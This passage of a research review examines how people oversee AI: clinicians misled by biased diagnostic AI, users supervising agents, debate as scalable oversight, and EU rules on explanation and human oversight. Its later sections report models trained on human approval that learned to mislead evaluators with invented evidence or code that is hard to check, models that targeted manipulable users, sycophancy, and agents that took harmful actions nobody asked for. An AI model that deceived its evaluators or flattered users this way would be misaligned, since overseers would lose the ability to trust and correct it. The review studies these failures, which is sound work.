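| | AI's answer only | With heatmap |
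|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard AI raised it. At these rates, an AI that shows only its answers would lower their accuracy overall if its bias affected more than about one patient in five.

Heatmaps did not undo the harm. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect, and even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the loss. The averages slightly favour heatmaps with both kinds of AI. This differs from the usual result with lay people, in which explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, but the differences here are too small to support a conclusion.

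Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the AI in these cases focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some still diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmap marked features outside the lungs. They may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Clinicians unaware of such bias may assume that a heatmap highlighting a rib is just imprecise.

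Specialists have not gained much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Berger and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Chanda and colleagues (2024) in which dermatologists diagnosed melanoma, and found that explained advice was no better than plain advice.

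Berger and colleagues had more success with a different procedure, in which the dermatologist and the AI judge each case separately and a second dermatologist decides if they disagree. This raised accuracy by 3 percentage points without any explanations from the AI, though each disagreement takes up a second specialist's time.

An explanation can also be sound when the AI's answer is wrong. For example, a program might correctly point out fluid at the base of a lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with no explanation and others with one of three kinds, in text or images. Explanations helped when the explanation and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. They did harm when only one was right, because a poor explanation led people to doubt a right answer and a good one led them to accept a wrong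 answer. Making explanations more accurate could therefore make an AI's errors harder to reject, unless its answers also improve. In Jabbour and colleagues' biased cases, the answer and the heatmap were both wrong, so the explanation should have helped, but the benefit was small and uncertain.

Clinicians nevertheless want explanations, as they did in 1981. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box around the suspicious area together with a written report. But across all kinds of explanation, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

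### Specialists, trainees and lay people

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) expected doctors with less training in reading images to gain more from annotations on the X-ray. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal medicine and emergency physicians did become significantly more accurate with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. But the advice was correct, so the gain doesn't show that annotations help non-specialists tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Gaube and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations increase reliance on incorrect advice.

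Among radiologists, the gain from AI also varies with skill. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists with equally well-calibrated confidence, those one standard deviation more accurate on their own gained 0.69 points less from the AI, which is partly to be expected because they had fewer errors to correct. Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those whose confidence was better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 points more. Radiologists who know which of their own readings are doubtful can better judge when to rely on the AI. These are correlations, but they agree with the finding that a confidence score has to suit its user's own confidence.

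*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) brings together four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. The paper reports 330 clinicians, but the groups it describes add up to 314. Three of the four AIs were simulated. The table's last two columns give odds ratios, where 1 means that the two behaviours being compared were equally common.

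| Task | Participants | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice, against keeping it | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice, against correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 radiologists | 79% | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 orthopaedists | not given | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 medical professionals | 56% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
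| Endoscopy videos | 274 specialists and trainees | not given | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |

Across the four studies, the first ratio is 0.19 and the second is 2.00. When clinicians and the AI disagreed, underreliance was more common than overreliance. The radiologists hardly ever gave up a right answer because of the AI, but they also ignored most of its corrections. This was partly justified, because the AI was no more accurate than they were. The ECG readers, who were far less accurate than their AI, relied on it more.

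The endoscopy ratios imply that clinicians switched to correct advice in roughly a third of disagreements and to wrong advice in somewhat under a fifth. Both rates are close to those in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, so medical training seems to have changed little about how people respond to an AI that contradicts them, at least in this task.

Two of the four studies varied the explanations. In the MRI study, radiologists agreed with the AI less often when it came with a heatmap, and when they did agree, they were wrong more often. Among radiologists with low confidence, every change of mind was for the better with plain advice, but with heatmaps more changes were for the worse than for the better. The study had only twelve radiologists, so that subgroup was a few people. In the ECG study, novices changed their answers in about a quarter of cases after plain advice, but much less often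 after a written explanation. However, the explanation always came after the plain advice, when the easily persuaded novices had already switched. A cardiologist had also deliberately written 40% of the explanations to be wrong or irrelevant.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) compares 153 primary care physicians with 623 members of the public in diagnosing skin conditions with AI help. The effect of explanations depended on expertise, but when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. This suggests that physicians are as easily swayed by a first suggestion as lay people are. It also supports letting people answer before they see advice, although that step did not help lay participants in a different task, predicting whether students would drop out. A first opinion may be more useful in dermatology because a rash offers more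 to look at than a student's file.

### Explanations from language models

Patients and doctors now also get fluent medical explanations from language models. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied how such explanations affect prescribing. The participants, described as physicians in the abstract, were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year. Each chose medicines for fifteen cases taken from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In one case, a 68-year-old man needed a drug for his blood fats after a heart attack.

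The students divided 100 percentage points among five medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half also saw GPT-4o's reasons. All the students earned more for putting points on the right medicine, and good decisions also increased a donation to patients. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, and the students had scored 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

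The paper defines accuracy as the share of points students put on the right medicine. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 percentage points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. Overall, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points because the AI was usually right. The exact sizes are unsettled because *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft on the same decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.6. The effect also depended on what the student had thought first.

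| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Final accuracy, no explanation | Final accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Most of the drop in the third row came from the advice itself. Students who had been right put only about a third of their points on the right medicine after GPT-4o contradicted them, even when it gave no reasons. Adding an explanation lowered this by another 14 points. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong.

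Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the shift in students' points more after wrong advice than after right advice. But wrong advice more often contradicts what a student already thinks, so it leaves more points to move, and students shifted further after wrong advice even without explanations. Anything that makes people follow advice more readily would widen the difference. A greater willingness to accept advice, right or wrong, explains the results at least as well as a reduced ability to tell good advice from bad.

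The paper also divides the students by competence and confidence. Explanations helped "overconfident novices" most, with a net gain of 9.9 points, and slightly harmed "humble experts", who lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. The "experts" were students whose first answers were better than the median. The differences between the groups when the AI was wrong are not statistically significant, so they are a poor basis for deciding which doctors should see explanations.

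The abstract claims that selective explanations are worth $2.59 billion a year, against $1.82 billion for explaining everything. These are modeled estimates, which multiply the students' gains by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and by $11,000 per error. For explaining everything, which gained 3.3 points, the product is about $182 billion, a hundred times the printed figure. The ranking of the two policies is also doubtful. The selective policy shows explanations only to the less competent half, who gained 4.7 points, but the calculation seems to apply this gain to everyone. Averaged over both halves, the gain is less than 2.5 points, which is smaller than the 3.3 points from explaining everything to everyone.

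Practising doctors have answered questions more accurately with help from language models that cite their sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries answered questions alone, then again after seeing the answers and sources given by a system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

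The 23 reversals are 4% of the answers that physicians had got right at first, but CORA probably agreed with most of those answers, so physicians had little reason to change them. If CORA contradicted 50 of them, for example, physicians abandoned almost half of those 50. Every physician saw the sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing a language-model agent's output. They too sometimes abandoned correct diagnoses.

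### Probabilities and confidence scores

Khanna and colleagues also tested a simple uncertainty cue. Some students saw one recommended medicine, while others saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The table shows the students' accuracy after the advice.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One medicine | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One medicine, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
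| Two medicines with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two medicines with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues stress that explanations did more harm alongside probabilities, lowering students' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points alongside a single recommended medicine. The difference between those two losses could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better on these cases than students who saw one medicine, both with explanations and without. Their advantage may have little to do with uncertainty, because the second medicine on the list was presumably sometimes the right one, and a single recommendation would have hidden it.

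Even a student who paid close attention to the probabilities would have learned little about which answers to doubt. In the half of the cases where GPT-4o was most confident, it was right 74.4% of the time, barely more than its overall rate.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors saw a calibrated confidence score with every AI diagnosis. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI was right 71% of the time, with confidence scores ranging from 50% to 95%, so the scores were a fairly good guide to when to defer. Yet the doctors accepted far more wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high. The sample is a reason for some caution, because the researchers recruited the doctors through Prolific and excluded people who scored near chance in case they had lied about their qualifications.

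A warning that the AI is unsure also helps only if the doctor has a better answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a panel of five specialists graded every possible treatment in a set of difficult cases. Physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions. The amateurs in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same trouble when predicting incomes.

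### Closer to the ward

Accuracy on stored cases is only an indirect guide to what happens with patients. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The eight include surveys, controlled experiments and prospective deployments. The one the review considers most rigorous compared counterfactuals with two kinds of heatmap. However, its 118 participants were not medical experts, and it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction.

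*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tested intensive-care doctors in more realistic conditions, using a simulation suite where an experimenter played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors read the data, examined a mannequin and told the nurse how much fluid and vasopressor to give for the next hour. The AI's advice came with explanations and was safe for some patients and unsafe for others. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of those safety ratings.

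Even in careful experiments, it can be hard to tell whether bad advice or a hard case caused a mistake. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with advice that was right for 18 and wrong for six. Everyone saw the same wrong advice on the same six images. If those images happened to be ambiguous, people would have made more mistakes on them even with correct advice or no advice.

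Doctors on a ward can also gather more information before deciding whether the AI is wrong, which vignettes don't allow. If a heatmap highlights the bones instead of the lungs, they can order a blood test or ask a colleague to look at the scan. A vignette study doesn't measure the benefit of an explanation that prompts such checks.

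## Oversight of AI agents and of more capable AI

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually order another test before treating the patient. Someone supervising an AI agent may not get that chance, because an agent acts as well as answers. An agent asked to book a trip may choose a flight and pay for it before the user notices that the ticket is for the wrong day.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make errors. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, it succeeds in 82% of ten-step tasks but only 55% of thirty-step tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this effect of having more steps from errors that the agent stores and reuses, and from single errors that cause several later ones. An agent that misreads a hotel price early on may use that figure to rank and recommend hotels, and each later step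 will look sensible.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch such errors, and that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. People therefore have to supervise agents while the agents are working, and an interface can help them do this in several ways.

| What the user sees | When | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
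|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent starts | A misunderstood request or missing step | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Approval request | Before an action | A dangerous or unwanted action | A harmless-looking action based on an earlier error |
| Log | During or after the task | A wrong turn at any step | Sources and options the agent never considered |
| Final summary | After the task | An implausible result | How the agent got there |

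### Reviewing plans and approving steps

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5 as it did six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the tasks ended correctly.

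| Task | Agent alone | User checks actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. Editing the alarm plan, which was already correct, led to significantly worse results. On the trip, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and checking its actions let some people correct the choice.

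Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Judging from the published averages, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the good ones, so their trust didn't distinguish between the two. This comparison is a little harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The agent completed a credit-card task correctly 78% of the time with a plan that the researchers had marked down, and it failed in about a third of the cases where the plan got top marks, so a plan that looks good is weak evidence about the result.

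Taking part in planning and execution raised people's workload and lowered their confidence, and neither kind of involvement made their trust better match the agent's performance. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its success rates mean little for current agents. But newer models write plans that are at least as tidy, so judging a plan by its looks is probably still a problem.

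### Reading the log

People can find the step where an agent went wrong by reading its log, if they have the patience. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each of their three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

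In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, usually because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the people affected noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price, and only two participants noticed.

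The second study compared ways of summarising a finished log. People identified 39% of the wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, they took longer with the checklist, and the two displays were used with different tasks. People who accepted wrong results often said the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, but an agent can take sensible steps and still misread a page.

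The researchers then built the checklist into the log, linked each requirement to its evidence, and compared this display with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log. Twelve people made four judgements with each display, so the difference was two decisions. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display, so the two extra correct decisions came from accepting more right results.

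With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong result were more confident in that decision, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The design may have contributed, because the researchers had based the checklist's ticks on the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

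### Errors that pass the tests

Programmers have an advantage over other users of agents because they can run the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by having 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

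One hidden defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far people got in the 71 usable cases with a hidden defect.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
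| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most participants checked something, but many checks could not have revealed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants usually rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect.

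Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the rise. Their confidence didn't become a better guide to whether they had succeeded.

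People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. This is weak evidence that a failure makes people alert and a success quickly makes them relax, because the second figure comes from only six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, people fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether they came before or after the visible failure.

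### What usage records show

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Records of agents doing real work avoid this problem. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey of 86 deployed systems found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate them.

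The most detailed figures on individual users come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

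People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic report, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

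Usage logs cannot show whether an approval was correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user approves 97%. The 30 refusals could include all ten dangerous requests or none. The logs also don't show whether the user read a request, or whether a user who rejected a plan had found a mistake or changed their mind.

For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve". An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

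Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The automatic check also did better in Anthropic's records of real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Even with these caveats, a refusal rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is low. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

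Reducing the number of cases people review requires choosing the right ones to send them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system was presumably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

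### When the AI knows more than its overseer

Many proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it, just as someone who can't solve a maze can still trace a coloured route to the exit. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022), arguing that it holds in many fields, including academic research and choosing consumer products. But how hard it is to check something depends on the person as well as the task. The beginners in the coding study could run the agent's programs, yet they missed five out of six hidden defects.

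*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to make checking easier. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides between them. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can point to it, so the judge has to assess only that claim, not the whole argument. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper supports the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single proof can solve the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could solve the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

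Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the text argued for different answers, and the interface marked which of their quotations were genuine. The judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

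In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues compared debates with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. People played the experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar advantage of about 10% on disputed statements about COVID-19 and the climate. The gain was smaller for judges who started out sceptical of the mainstream view.

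Stories suit debate well because the judge lacks only the text, and a genuine quotation can settle the question. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat judges answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate seems to work well for giving judges facts they lack, but there is much less evidence that it can make up for a lack of skill.

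### Training on human approval

Developers also train models on people's judgements, rewarding answers that evaluators approve. If evaluators sometimes approve wrong answers, a model can earn more reward by becoming either more accurate or more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human approval and correctness separately. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train models on human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on the reading questions, and by 18 percentage points on the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to deceive, but they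 learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers to the reading questions. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' simple tests, similar to the code with hidden defects in the coding study.

Later work found similar effects when the approval comes from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users could be manipulated, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well towards the others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,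 which may have contributed to the problem. Tests in which users compared versions had looked favourable, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Optimists such as Leike do not expect unaided people to keep up with AI systems. They want other AI systems to help people check, and see the failures of hurried evaluators as a reason to build that help. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code, and report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that these critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also flagged some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

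Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions harder for people to check in a short time. They then trained one version to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people became better at judging the first version's solutions and worse at judging the second's, so training a model to mislead a checker also made it better at misleading people.

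Sceptics doubt that the AI with the right answer can always show the judge what is wrong with the other side's case. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this problem in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it. The judge then hears a detailed argument from one debater and only an assurance from the other that something in it is wrong. Sceptics add that researchers can score today's judges because they already know the answers, but nobody could score the answers of a system more capable than any person.

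In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a form of debate in which an AI can challenge a claim without having to find the exact mistake. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that honest debaters can win this kind of debate, provided that the conclusion does not depend on very small changes in those estimates.

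## Legal rules on explanation and human oversight

Several laws depend on people checking what AI systems produce. Many of these laws also require explanations, for different purposes. Suppose a lender's program recommends refusing a loan. An explanation can help the loan officer decide whether to follow the recommendation, the applicant decide whether to challenge the refusal, and a regulator who examines thousands of refusals find out whether the lender discriminates. Nearly all the experiments on reliance tested people in the loan officer's position.

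### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. One group, listed in Annex III, includes software for recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The other, defined through Annex I, is AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

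Article 13 governs what providers tell deployers. The current text (European Commission, *Article 13*) requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state how accurate it is and which known circumstances may affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance on particular groups of people. They must include information that helps explain the system's output only "where applicable".

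Article 13 of the EU AI Act works only if the information it requires changes which answers people accept. Explanations of single answers have added very little to people's accuracy on average. Information about where a system fails looks more promising, since Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people how an AI performed on groups of similar cases can raise their accuracy. Article 13 is stricter about reporting accuracy than about explaining outputs, which fits this evidence. But the information goes into the instructions, so a hospital can comply even if the doctor reading a scan never opens the manual.

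The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines this duty for courts.

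Article 14 is based on two empirical claims. The first is that people with suitable tools can recognise wrong outputs, but clinicians shown heatmaps from a biased AI mostly failed to do so. The second is that people who know about automation bias are less prone to it. But this awareness may only make a radiologist more careful in general, since it doesn't show her which scans the AI has misread. The best evidence that awareness does more than this comes from the experiment with a standing disclaimer, and that evidence was weak.

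For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 4%. That figure could be as high as 20% if they misjudge the same blurred photographs. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

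### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected people | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
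| Articles 13 and 14, Annex I products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before these dates | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless they are meant for public authorities or their design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to meet Articles 13 and 14.

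Legislators attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes these standards as still to come. Some national authorities have issued their own advice in the meantime. For example, Spain's AI agency has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the June 2024 text.

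The omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 14 still depends on overseers who understand what the system can and cannot do.

### Reasons for the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). A bank could probably do this without explaining how the model works internally.

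This right has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start in December 2027, so the right may have little effect until then. Legal 500 reports that the Commission has so far issued only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a company can't take a system out of the category just by having a person make the final decision.

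An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the omnibus on AI left unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions, for example where a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

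Because of the word "solely", whether the law applies depends on how people behave. A clerk who signs whatever the program recommends has hardly made the decision. European data protection authorities therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) went further and held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that the lender relies on it this way, because a clerk who carefully checks an accurate score will also agree with it most of the time.

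In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what credit reference agencies must explain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

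A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were involved.

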